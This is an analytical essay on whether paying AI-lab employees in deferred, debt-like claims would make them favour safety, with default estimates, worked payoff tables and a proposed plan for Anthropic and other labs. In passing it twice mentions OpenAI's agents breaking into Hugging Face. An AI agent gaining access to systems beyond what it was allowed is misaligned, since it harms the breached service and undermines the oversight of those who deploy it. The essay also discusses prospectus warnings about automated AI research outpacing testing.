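The implied chances of default are too high. Hardly anyone believes Nvidia, one of the most profitable companies in the world, has an 11 percent chance of defaulting within five years. The estimates are inflated because investors want to be paid for more than their average loss. Companies tend to default when the economy is weak and investors are losing money elsewhere, so investors demand extra for that risk. They also charge more for debt that is hard to sell or, like Anthropic's, hard to assess.

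Past defaults suggest a much lower figure. In S&P's long-run records, roughly 4 percent of companies rated BB+ default within five years, or about 0.8 percent a year. Losses at that rate would justify a spread of only half a percentage point. But most of those companies were older than Anthropic and none had promised to spend $900 billion, so their record may understate its risk. Anthropic's true risk probably lies between 4 and 31 percent. About 10 percent is defensible, though nobody has a good basis for a precise number.

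AI harm accounts for only part of the risk of default. Bond investors complain about spending, profits and the lack of a long track record. If the chance of default over five years is 10 percent and harm accounts for a tenth of that, the engineer's expected loss is $840 from harm and $7,560 from everything else. An employee who thought hard about default would therefore think mostly about sales and funding.

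### OpenAI and the labs inside larger companies

OpenAI has no credit rating from the main agencies and long relied on partners to borrow on its behalf. In late 2025 it had not yet drawn on a $4 billion credit line, while SoftBank, Oracle and CoreWeave had borrowed at least $30 billion to invest in it or build its data centres, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Backers Could Rack Up $100 Billion in Debt*. By July 2026 OpenAI had itself committed to spend more than $665 billion on chips and data centres.

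OpenAI appears to be a riskier debtor than Anthropic. It loses more money, and AIR Platforms, a start-up that uses AI to rate borrowers, rates OpenAI below investment grade and Anthropic as investment grade, according to Forbes Türkiye's *Yapay zeka destekli girişimden OpenAI ve Anthropic’e kredi notu* (2026). OpenAI also accounts for about half of the $638 billion that customers have contracted to spend with Oracle. S&P has cut Oracle's rating to the lowest investment grade.

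Staff at Google DeepMind are in a different position because their employer belongs to Alphabet. Alphabet would fail to pay them after an accident at DeepMind only if the accident also bankrupted Google's search and advertising business. If Alphabet had a 0.5 percent chance of defaulting within five years, for any reason, the average loss on a promise of $140,000 would be $420. Deferred pay there would be almost as safe as a bank deposit, so it would give staff little reason to be more careful.

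Much the same is true of Meta. Investors have charged Meta and Alphabet only modestly more for recent loans, despite how much they have borrowed. Bonds for one Meta data-centre project had to offer 7.5 percent in July, according to Hindustan Times' *The Price to Finance the AI Data Center Boom Is Rising* (2026), but they run until 2048, and the borrower was a separate company that owns most of the project.

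SpaceX, which now includes Elon Musk's AI lab, lies in between. All three main agencies gave it an investment-grade rating soon after it listed in June. It then sold $25 billion of bonds, which immediately fell in price. *OpenAI与Anthropic游说标普争取BBB-评级* (鲍, 2026) reports that investors have since demanded a wider spread than the rating implies. SpaceX's AI staff could lose their deferred pay because of trouble in the rocket or satellite business, which they don't control.

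A parent company could make deferred pay riskier by having the lab alone owe the money, with no guarantee from the rest of the group. Alphabet could then remain financially healthy while DeepMind's staff lost their deferred pay. But Alphabet would probably pay them anyway, because it would want to keep its researchers.

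## Whether fear of default would make lab staff cautious or hurried

An employee with a deferred claim wants the lab to be able to pay on the due date. Avoiding a disaster helps with that, but so does outselling rivals. The argument that debt-like pay would slow a lab down runs as follows:

1. Staff would lose much of their deferred pay if the lab defaulted.
2. A rushed release makes an accident more likely, and a large enough accident would make the lab default.
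3. Slowing down would therefore lower the lab's overall chance of default.
4. Staff would see this and press for slower releases.

Fear of default could make lab staff hurry. A slower lab may have fewer accidents and still be more likely to default, because it could lose customers to faster rivals. A lab that has promised suppliers hundreds of billions of dollars needs to keep most of its customers to pay them. If falling behind is the most likely way for such a lab to fail, staff who fear default should want more revenue, and the obvious way to get it is to release better models sooner.

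Trout describes competition between labs as an existential race for market share. He also lists a firm's wish to survive among the forces that can make it take too much or too little care.

### What Anthropic tells investors about falling behind

Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that its core business plan is "closing the loop", and that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it doesn't do this. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the phrase for a possible future in which AI agents build and train new models themselves. If Mowshowitz is right, anyone Anthropic owes money has a financial reason to want AI research automated, the development that most worried the signers of "Pacing the Frontier".

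The passages that news outlets have quoted or paraphrased are milder. Anthropic warns that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors", according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. It also warns that slow growth could strain its cash and raise the risk of default under its financing agreements, because customers pay by usage while many infrastructure costs are fixed, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. These two warnings contain most of the argument for hurrying, but neither is a forecast. Companies list whatever might go wrong, as Jay Ritter, an expert on stock-market listings, says in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

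Anthropic's amended prospectus of 2 November complicates the reading Mowshowitz published five days earlier. According to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, Anthropic says in the prospectus that it does not currently expect to be able to let Claude design and build new frontier models safely without meaningful human oversight. Anthropic may therefore have told investors that its business depends on something it can't yet do safely. A less drastic possibility is that AI greatly speeds up research while people stay in charge. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that it may "imminently" reach its own threshold for dramatically faster progress due to AI.

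Automated research could also cause the accident that a creditor fears. CBS News reports that Anthropic warns models could pass flaws on to their successors, and that new models could arrive faster than the company can test them. A creditor would have to weigh that danger against the risk of losing to a rival.

A lab can fall behind quickly. More than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak, and models that anyone can download trail the best closed ones by only about four months. A six-month delay would lose Anthropic less revenue than the first figure suggests, since many customers moved to a newer Claude only because Anthropic offered one, and they might have kept paying for the old one, at least until a rival released something better.

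### Two routes to default

Suppose a lab has a 4 percent chance of defaulting within five years because of an accident, and a 6 percent chance of defaulting because rivals overtake it. A slowdown would halve the accident risk but raise the risk of being overtaken. The lab has promised one engineer $140,000, of which the engineer would recover 40 percent in a default. A colleague holds shares that will be worth $100,000 if the lab survives and nothing if it defaults. The table shows how the slowdown changes the amount each can expect on average. All the figures are invented.

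| Risk of defeat after the slowdown | Total risk of default | Promise of $140,000 | Shares, if the slowdown doesn't affect their value | Shares, if it makes them worth 5% less |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6% (no change) | 8% | +$1,680 | +$2,000 | −$2,600 |
| 7% | 9% | +$840 | +$1,000 | −$3,550 |
| 8% | 10% | $0 | $0 | −$4,500 |
| 10% | 12% | −$1,680 | −$2,000 | −$6,400 |

The engineer with the promise favours the slowdown as long as the risk of defeat stays below 8 percent, because it then rises by less than the accident risk falls. The colleague has the same limit if the slowdown doesn't affect what the shares are worth when the lab survives. They disagree only when the slowdown also lowers that value. Even with no extra risk of defeat, the colleague would accept a drop of at most 2.2 percent in the shares' value, and so would oppose a slowdown that lowered it by 5 percent.

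Replacing shares with debt could therefore change an employee's mind about a slowdown that reduces the lab's growth without threatening its survival. A few more weeks of testing at a lab with plenty of cash is probably such a slowdown. Pausing the training of new models for two years while rivals carried on would be a far larger commercial risk, and the lab's creditors would probably object along with its shareholders.

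The limit changes if creditors recover different amounts after an accident and after a commercial defeat. They favour the slowdown when

fall in accident risk × (1 − recovery after an accident) > rise in defeat risk × (1 − recovery after a defeat)

If victims' claims cut the recovery rate after an accident to 10 percent, the engineer would accept a risk of defeat of up to 9 percent. But a defeated lab might also leave its creditors very little, since its models would be out of date and its suppliers would claim for abandoned contracts. With a recovery rate of 10 percent after a defeat and 40 percent after an accident, the limit would be 7.3 percent.

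An accident risk of 4 percent also favours the case for caution, because it is higher than the previous section's rough estimate for Anthropic. That estimate was a 10 percent chance of default over five years, with harm from AI causing a tenth of it, so preventing every accident would lower the risk of default by 1 percentage point. A creditor who would recover as much after an accident as after a defeat would therefore reject even a perfect safety programme if it raised the risk of defeat from 9 percent to more than 10.

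Debt can even make someone hurry more than shares would. Suppose releasing a model early would bring in enough money to cut the risk of defeat from 6 to 5 percent, but would add a 5 percent chance of an incident that the lab survives but that cuts its share price by 30 percent. The engineer with the promise would gain $840 on average, while the colleague with shares would lose $500. Any incident that lowers the share price costs shareholders money, but it costs creditors money only if it leads to default. OpenAI's valuation rose after its agents broke into Hugging Face, so an incident would have to be worse than that one to cut a lab's share price by 30 percent.

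All of this assumes that the lab slows down alone. Anthropic supports a pause only if several well-resourced labs in several countries stop under the same conditions, Fortune (2026) reported in June. Rivals could not pull ahead during such a pause, although the lab would still have to pay for computing power. A joint slowdown would also prevent more of the accidents that creditors care about. According to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, Anthropic warns that a serious incident at any frontier lab could damage its business. If half of the 4 percent accident risk came from other companies' models, halving the risk at one lab would reduce the total by 1 percentage point, while halving it everywhere would reduce it by 2. Fear of default therefore gives staff a stronger reason to support an agreement between labs than to ask their own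 employer to slow down first.

### Keeping quiet about a flaw

Suppose an engineer with the $140,000 promise finds a security flaw in a model that the lab already sells. Telling customers would drive some of them away and raise the lab's chance of default by 3 percentage points. Saying nothing would leave a 10 percent chance of a disaster that would raise the chance of default by 20 points, for an average increase of 2 points. Disclosure costs the engineer $2,520 on average and silence costs $1,680, without counting the harm a disaster would do to other people.

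An engineer who holds shares also gains from hiding a flaw, often more than one who is owed debt, because news of the flaw would lower the share price even if the lab survived. Replacing shares with debt would therefore not usually make concealment more tempting, but adding debt to the shares would. The due date also matters, because an engineer due to be paid next year risks almost nothing by staying quiet if nobody is likely to discover the flaw before then.

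Staff with either kind of pay would want the lab to fix the flaw if it could do so cheaply and discreetly. Fear of default might therefore encourage them to report problems to managers but discourage them from telling regulators or the public. That would be a serious drawback when outsiders need the information to protect themselves.

An engineer worried about default may stay silent without feeling that they are concealing anything. Anthropic regularly has to judge whether a model is safe enough to release, according to NDTV Profit, and UA.News reports that the company has admitted it did not always notice promptly when its development was speeding up. When the evidence is this unclear, the engineer may sincerely conclude that the lab can keep selling the model.

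### A lab with nothing left to lose

Debt-like pay does more to discourage recklessness when a lab is close to bankruptcy and its shareholders are tempted to gamble for resurrection. For an AI lab, that gamble could mean releasing a powerful model before it has finished testing it.

Suppose the release has a 15 percent chance of earning enough to pay everyone in full, and would otherwise leave nothing. The engineer who was promised $140,000 would then get $21,000 on average. If closing the lab would instead pay creditors 40 percent of what they are owed, the engineer would get $56,000 and should oppose the release.

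This restraint disappears if the lab waits too long. Once closing would pay the engineer only 10 percent, or $14,000, the engineer would get more on average from the gamble and wants the release as much as the shareholders do. In this example, creditors start to favour the gamble when the recovery rate falls below the gamble's chance of success. A lab that owes its suppliers enormous sums could reach that point while it still has billions of dollars in the bank.

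Creditors would also welcome a takeover by a richer company that agreed to pay the lab's debts. That might prevent the reckless release, but a creditor would have no financial reason to ask how carefully the buyer handles dangerous models.

### Leaving, or asking for the money early

Staff who think their lab may fail can look for another job instead of trying to make the lab safer. The deferred pay they are already owed gives them little reason to leave, because resigning would not protect it. But a lab in trouble would have to persuade them to accept new promises of deferred pay every year, and those would be worth less and less.

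The researchers whom rivals most want to hire would probably leave first. Their departure could make the lab more likely to fail and give the rest a reason to follow, much as a few large withdrawals can start a run on a bank.

A lab that pays in shares has trouble keeping worried employees sooner than one that uses debt-like pay, because their holdings lose value as soon as its share price falls. Debt-like pay might therefore keep employees at the lab for longer, at least until default becomes a real possibility.

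Employees might also demand early payment. If a lab the size of Anthropic owed each of its 5,300 staff $140,000, the total would be $742 million, less than 1 percent of the cash Anthropic had before its listing. A management that badly wanted to keep its researchers could easily afford to agree. The researchers would then have no deferred pay at stake during the crisis it was meant to help prevent.

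### Who would take the job

If employees could choose between shares and a promise of a fixed payment later, the promise would appeal to people who dislike financial risk, doubt the lab will grow much, or expect to stay for years. But someone who doubts the lab will grow may think AI is overrated, and so see little danger in it.

The promise of deferred pay could deter some of the people most worried about AI. An engineer who sees a 20 percent chance that a catastrophe will make money worthless within five years should value a payment due after five years at least a fifth less than if there were no such risk. Listed shares are more attractive to this engineer, who can sell them as they vest and spend the money.

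A lab that wanted more careful staff could test applicants' judgement about safety directly, which seems a better way to choose them than looking at what kind of pay they prefer.

Letting employees choose would also create the same selection problem as in the studies of executives. To find out whether the deferred pay itself made people more careful, a lab would have to assign it by lottery or introduce it for everyone hired after a certain date.

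### Caution about money and caution about models

An employee who wants to protect a fixed claim could ask a lab to borrow less and build fewer data centres. They could also ask it to test its models for longer. The theory of inside debt predicts the first request much more clearly than the second.

| Decision | Risk of default through an accident | Risk of default through commercial defeat | What a creditor would want |
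| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sign another long contract for computing power | Little direct effect | Lower if demand grows, higher if it doesn't | Usually no |
| Keep more cash and expand less | Little direct effect | Lower in a slump | Usually yes |
| Test for flaws that could bankrupt the lab | Lower | Slightly higher | Usually yes |
| Test for harms that nobody could trace to the lab | No effect | Slightly higher | No |
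| Release a profitable model some months early | Higher | Lower | Depends on the sizes of the two changes |

The evidence from executives is stronger on finances than on research. Chief executives with more inside debt borrowed less and kept more working capital. The finding that they also spent less on research is shaky and doesn't show which projects they cut.

Creditors and shareholders might disagree about how Anthropic rents computing power. Rijo reports that the company blamed its third-quarter operating loss partly on $5 billion of computing power under short-term commitments, which cost significantly more than comparable capacity under multi-year contracts. A shareholder who expects rapid growth would want to lock in the lower price, but a creditor might accept the higher one because the lab could stop renting within months if demand fell.

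Financial caution could still slow AI development, since a lab with fewer data centres can't train such large models. It could also relieve some of the pressure to rush, because a lab with small fixed bills is much less likely to go bankrupt if it falls behind. But these benefits depend on when staff receive their claims. Staff who already hold claims before a lab signs a contract for computing power have reason, as creditors, to argue for a smaller contract. Once the lab has signed, its creditors need it to earn enough revenue to cover the contract.

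Anthropic has already signed many contracts, so deferred pay introduced now would create some of this pressure for revenue from the start. The company may still be able to cut back, though. Yeni Şafak reports that Anthropic's firm commitments for chips and servers total at least $417 billion, and that including cancellable or planned contracts nearly doubles the total. Employees who feared default could start by asking the company to drop some of the cancellable or planned ones.

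## What a deferred-pay plan for an AI lab would look like and cost

The published debate about pay at AI labs has mostly been about risk evaluators, the people who judge whether a new model is safe enough to train or release. Labs pay many of them largely in equity, which would probably lose value if the lab stopped releasing models. An evaluator who warns that a model is unsafe therefore risks losing a lot of money. Some people who worry about AI risk have proposed paying evaluators the same amount in cash instead.

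Paying evaluators in cash would be cheap, because labs have few of them. The average OpenAI employee received $1.5 million of stock pay in 2025. Paying 100 evaluators that amount in cash would cost $150 million a year, compared with the $45 billion OpenAI expects to burn in 2026.

But equity can make a warning more believable. If an evaluator with $10 million in shares asks the lab to cancel a launch, colleagues can see that the evaluator expects to lose money by it. Economists call this a costly signal. Colleagues may also accept a painful decision more readily from someone who is paid as they are. Some people who take this objection seriously still favour cash. Not every lab is well run, but in one that is, a warning would lead to a response agreed in advance, and nobody would ask what it had cost the evaluator.

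A fixed claim on the lab looks like a poor way to pay evaluators. Unlike cash, it gives them a stake in the lab's solvency, which can be a reason to keep quiet about a flaw. An evaluator's call for a delay is also a weaker signal if they hold debt rather than shares, since a creditor may gain from the delay. Debt-like pay makes more sense for the people who decide how much risk a lab should take than for those who measure it.

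### What happens to pay in a pause

*Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly*, an online essay, looks at a lab that has promised to stop training if its models become too dangerous. If it paused, the researchers who build its most capable models would lose their roles, and they could join rivals that hadn't stopped or start a revolt like the one that brought Sam Altman back to OpenAI. A lab that expects this has a strong reason never to pause. The essay suggests warning staff early, preparing other projects for them and offering unhappy employees paid leave, perhaps for years. A reader's comment says labs should pay mainly in money that keeps its value if work on more capable models stops.

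If a pause halved the lab's share price, an engineer with $1 million in shares would lose $500,000. An engineer owed $1 million in deferred pay would lose nothing if the lab stayed solvent. If the pause raised the lab's chance of default by 5 percentage points, the average loss on that deferred pay would be $30,000. Deferred pay would therefore remove most of the financial reason to fight a pause. Cash in the bank would remove all of it, but would give the engineer no stake in whether the lab survived.

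In an online dialogue, the users habryka and TurnTrout looked for a way to stop TurnTrout's wealth from depending on Google's share price, as he was about to join Google DeepMind. One of his ideas was for Google to promise him a fixed dollar value of stock on each future date, however many shares that took. This may be the closest anyone has come to proposing inside debt at an AI lab. But TurnTrout wanted to make Google's fortunes irrelevant to his decisions, and a fixed promise from a company as safe as Google would nearly do that.

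A commenter who described himself as an executive working on safety at Google replied that he almost never thought about the share price in his normal work. The exception was public statements, because a bad one could hurt the stock, though none could be good enough to help it. His experience suggests that changing how evaluators are paid would matter less than the cash proposal assumes. That may not hold at a company that sells only AI, where safety work may affect the share price far more than it does at Google.

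### Terms for a model plan

No lab has such a plan, so the terms below are a proposal based on the theory and on the failures of earlier schemes.

| Term | Model plan |
| --- | --- |
| Amount | A quarter of each year's stock grant |
| Relation to equity | Replaces shares of the same value |
| Payment date | Six years after the grant |
| Interest | Fixed on the day of the grant, at the lab's cost of unsecured borrowing |
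| Rank in bankruptcy | Beside suppliers, but behind people the lab has injured |
| Early payment | None |
| Leavers | Keep the claim and wait for the original date |
| Hedging | No hedging, selling or borrowing against the claim |

The deferred pay replaces some of an employee's shares because adding it on top would change little. Replacing a quarter is a compromise. Under the earlier formula, an employee with a quarter of their holdings in deferred pay would accept a failure risk of up to 14.3 percent, compared with 16.7 percent for someone with only shares. Replacing half would lower the limit to 11.1 percent, but it would make recruiting harder and give employees less reason to help the lab succeed.

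The delay before payment needs to be long enough for a badly made model to cause trouble before the money is paid. Five to seven years is defensible, and a longer wait makes the promise less attractive to employees. Making a new grant every year matters as much as the exact length, because a single promise gives an employee less reason to be cautious as its payment date approaches, while an employee with six overlapping promises always has several years of pay at stake.

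The interest rate should match what lenders would charge the lab for a similar unsecured loan, so that the promise is worth as much when it is made as the shares it replaces. The rate should not rise if the lab later becomes riskier, because the extra interest would compensate employees for the risk that the plan is meant to make them oppose.

Where employees should rank among the lab's creditors is harder to settle. In the earlier disaster example, a bankrupt lab had $40 billion left and owed $50 billion to victims and $50 billion to others, so the victims recovered $20 billion. If the lab also owed $5.3 billion to staff who ranked equally with the victims, the victims would get $19 billion. If it owed staff $59.5 billion, half the value of Anthropic's employee options in September, the victims would get $12.5 billion. A plan meant to protect the public should not take money from the people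 a lab has hurt, especially since Anthropic expects that insurance might not be available for a catastrophe. Employees could agree in their contracts to give the victims whatever they recover until the victims have been paid in full.

Ranking victims first also shifts employees' incentives further towards safety. Employees would recover nothing after a disaster that left victims unpaid, but could still recover perhaps 40 percent after an ordinary commercial failure. In the earlier example of a slowdown that halved a 4 percent accident risk, the engineer supported the slowdown as long as the risk of defeat by rivals stayed below 8 percent. With victims ranking first, that limit rises to 9.3 percent. But once a disaster has bankrupted the lab, employees have no financial reason to limit further damage.

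To rule out early payment, the contract must stop managers from changing the terms when bankruptcy is near. At Anthropic, the obvious body to approve any change is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic describes as a group of "financially disinterested trustees". But if Mowshowitz is right that the co-founders and employees can together overrule the trust, the people with most to gain from early payment might be able to change the terms without its consent, so the contract could also require the consent of an outside trustee.

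Employees who leave keep their claim to the deferred pay, so nobody has to forfeit it to resign in protest. The lab must also have no right to cancel a former employee's claim over criticism of the lab. Letting people keep their claims after they leave makes the plan look more like a pension under US law, so a lab would probably have to limit it to a small group of senior or highly paid staff.

Anthropic already forbids executives to hedge their shares. TurnTrout's contract mentioned a similar ban for all Google employees, although one commenter thought it covered only trades based on inside information. A deferred-pay plan would also have to ban insurance against the lab's default. Employees should still be free to sell their vested shares, because selling makes the deferred claim a larger part of their financial stake in the lab.

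### A plain promise or one that a disaster cancels

Under these terms, an employee loses money only if the lab defaults. A contingent award would also lose some or all of its value after a specified event, such as a serious accident, even if the lab could still pay its bills. OpenAI's finances held up after its agents broke into Hugging Face, so its staff would have lost nothing under a plain promise, but they could have lost money under a contingent award if its terms covered that kind of incident.

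By a rough estimate, Anthropic has a 1 percent chance of defaulting over five years because of harm from AI. An engineer with a plain promise of $140,000 would lose an average of $840 from that risk. If the lab instead cancelled the whole promise after an event with a 5 percent chance of happening (an invented figure), the average loss would be $7,000. The engineer would then demand more pay and have a stronger reason to hide an incident that might trigger the cancellation.

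AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes catastrophe bonds, which pay outside investors interest but cost them some or all of their principal if a defined disaster happens. It argues that these bonds could cover extreme risks that ordinary insurance can't, and push labs to adopt stricter safety standards. A contingent award would put a similar risk on people who can influence the lab from inside, but unlike a plain promise, it needs a workable trigger.

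### How far $5.3 billion would go

Anthropic's outstanding options in June 2026 were worth an average of about $18.5 million for each of the 5,300 staff it had three months later. If Anthropic also promised each of them $1 million in deferred pay, it would owe $5.3 billion. The highest chance of failure the average holder would accept would fall only from 16.7 to 16.2 percent.

The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO to mint thousands of millionaires* gives a newer figure that avoids the mismatched dates. It reports that the options were worth $119 billion on 30 September, the date of the headcount, or about $22.5 million a person. The same $1 million promise is even less effective against holdings of that size.

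| Change for the average holder | Equity left | Deferred pay | Total Anthropic would owe | Highest acceptable chance of failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | $22.5 million | None | None | 16.7% |
| Add $1 million | $22.5 million | $1 million | $5.3 billion | 16.3% |
| Add $7.5 million | $22.5 million | $7.5 million | $40 billion | 14.3% |
| Replace a quarter of the equity | $16.8 million | $5.6 million | $30 billion | 14.3% |
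| Replace half of the equity | $11.2 million | $11.2 million | $59.5 billion | 11.1% |

Anthropic could afford any of these. It had about $230 billion in cash after its listing, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing* (2026), so $5.3 billion is a little over 2 percent of that. Spread over six years, it would add about $220 million to the company's quarterly costs. *Anthropic clinches biggest IPO ever with $81 billion offering* (2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion and an operating loss of $567 million. The plan would have made that loss noticeably larger, but its six-year cost is close to the additional $5 billion that Anthropic spent on computing power in that quarter alone.

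Anthropic would get back options of equal value, so the $30 billion and $59.5 billion in the last two rows would not be net costs to shareholders. The main difficulty would be getting employees to agree, because about $73 billion of the options had already vested, and few people would give up a right they can exercise today for a payment in six years.

Individual holdings also differ enormously from the average. Hill, a marketplace for private-company shares, estimates that 598 employees other than the founders would each have at least $100 million in equity after the listing, or about $60 billion between them. Sacra, a research firm, estimates that about 2,800 current and former employees could have at least $1 million in vested equity. If that is right, at least 2,500 of the current staff have less. Both estimates come from models, and Reuters could not verify them. The $119 billion includes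 any options that former employees still hold, which raises the average per current employee, but leaves out restricted stock units and shares that staff already own, which lowers it.

The effect of the same $1 million therefore depends on how much equity a person holds. Someone with $100 million in equity would still accept a 16.6 percent risk of failure, while someone with $1 million in equity would accept only 11.1 percent, the same as an average holder who had swapped half their equity for debt.

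Unvested stock grants indicate how large a plan limited to new grants might become. Anthropic had $26.8 billion of expense from past equity awards still to record on 30 June, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus* (2026). If the company had granted a quarter of that as deferred pay, it would owe staff about $6.7 billion, or $1.3 million each. This total is similar to that of the $5.3 billion plan, but the deferred pay would replace equity and take years to build up.

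Suppose an engineer joins now and each year receives $250,000 in deferred pay and $750,000 in stock that vests over four years. Just after the sixth grant, the lab owes the engineer $1.5 million, ignoring interest and changes in the share price. An engineer who has kept every share has $4.5 million in equity and accepts a failure risk of 14.3 percent. One who has sold all the vested shares has $1.9 million in unvested stock and accepts a risk of only 11.9 percent. The plan would therefore have more effect at a company whose staff can easily sell their shares, as most Anthropic employees will be able to once the lock-up ends. The effect shrinks if the share price rises quickly.

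### What recruits would want in return

An engineer can sell listed shares as soon as they vest, but can't sell a locked-in promise of later pay. The promise also ties more of the engineer's savings to the lab their job already depends on. They would therefore value the promise at less than an outside investor would.

Nobody has measured this discount for AI staff. One commenter on habryka and TurnTrout's dialogue estimated that an investor with ordinary caution should give up about 4 percent a year to avoid holding only one very large company's stock. A promise of fixed deferred pay fluctuates less in value than shares but is harder to get out of, so 4 percent is a usable guess for its discount too.

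Suppose a promise pays 7 percent a year, the fair market rate, but the engineer wants 11 percent. A promise that replaces $250,000 of stock would grow to about $375,000 in six years, but the engineer would value it at only $201,000 today. To make up the difference, the lab would have to promise about $468,000. This would cost roughly $62,000 extra per engineer each year in today's money, or $330 million a year if 5,300 people received such grants. Without that increase, the engineer would value the promise at 83 percent of the stock it replaced if the wait were five years, 80 percent if it were six, and 77 percent if it were seven.

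Money might not be a serious obstacle, then, but a recruit could prefer a rival such as OpenAI, which has dropped even its six-month wait for equity. Some recruits might accept the plan because of its purpose. TurnTrout said he would give up at least 2 percent to shed his exposure to Google stock, partly to keep his judgement clear. But people like him might prefer cash, since deferred pay would still tie their savings to their employer.

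If employees lost their deferred pay by leaving, rivals could also buy it out. A rival could replace the engineer's $1.5 million with a signing bonus, and for a leading researcher the sum would hardly affect the negotiation. The model plan avoids this by letting leavers keep their claims, but it does nothing to retain employees, so the lab would still need stock or bonuses to do that.

### Whom the plan should cover

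In 2024 Anthropic advertised an administrative job managing calendars and organising conferences, and promised equity as "a major component" of pay. Whoever got the job may now be very rich but probably has little say over which models Anthropic releases. Replacing that person's equity with debt would cost as much as doing so for a researcher with the same holdings, but would do much less for safety.

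Limiting the plan to executives would focus it on the people closest to the decisions, but the company would have to owe them huge sums. Each of Anthropic's seven co-founders had a paper fortune of more than $20 billion after the listing, according to The Irish Times. To match the model plan's ratio of debt to equity, the company would have to owe each of them about $6.7 billion, or $47 billion in total. If the co-founders count only the fifth of their equity that they haven't pledged to give away, a total of $9.3 billion would be enough, but the pledges are revocable and not legally binding, according to IBTimes UK.

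Applying the plan only to new grants would barely affect long-serving executives either. In February 2026, Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, received 1.86 million restricted stock units, worth about $33 million at the $17.66 price the company then used for option grants. If a quarter of that had been deferred pay, Anthropic would owe him about $8 million, while his options from 2024 were worth about $1.1 billion at the listing price.

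The plan has a better chance with people who recently gained authority and don't yet have much equity. Outside directors are the clearest example. Financial Express reports that from 2027, Anthropic will pay each of its outside directors $100,000 a year in cash and $325,000 in stock. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who chairs the trust that chooses most of the board, receives a fixed fee instead. Trustees without a financial stake will therefore choose directors who receive about three-quarters of their basic board pay in stock.

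Anthropic could replace some of that stock with deferred pay for very little money. Dario and Daniela Amodei hold two of the seven board seats, so at most five directors come from outside the company, and their stock awards total no more than about $1.6 million a year. The board is also small enough that each director has a real chance of changing a decision. But a wealthy director may not care much about $325,000 in any form, and one who already has a large stake in Anthropic would need to be promised much more deferred pay.

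Besides the board, a lab could include senior researchers without much equity and newly hired managers who approve releases or large contracts for computing power. It could still pay evaluators in cash. The lab might limit the plan to 800 people, roughly the 15 percent of Anthropic's staff that a US court might still accept as a select group. If it promised each of them $250,000 a year, it would owe them $1.2 billion after six years, before interest.
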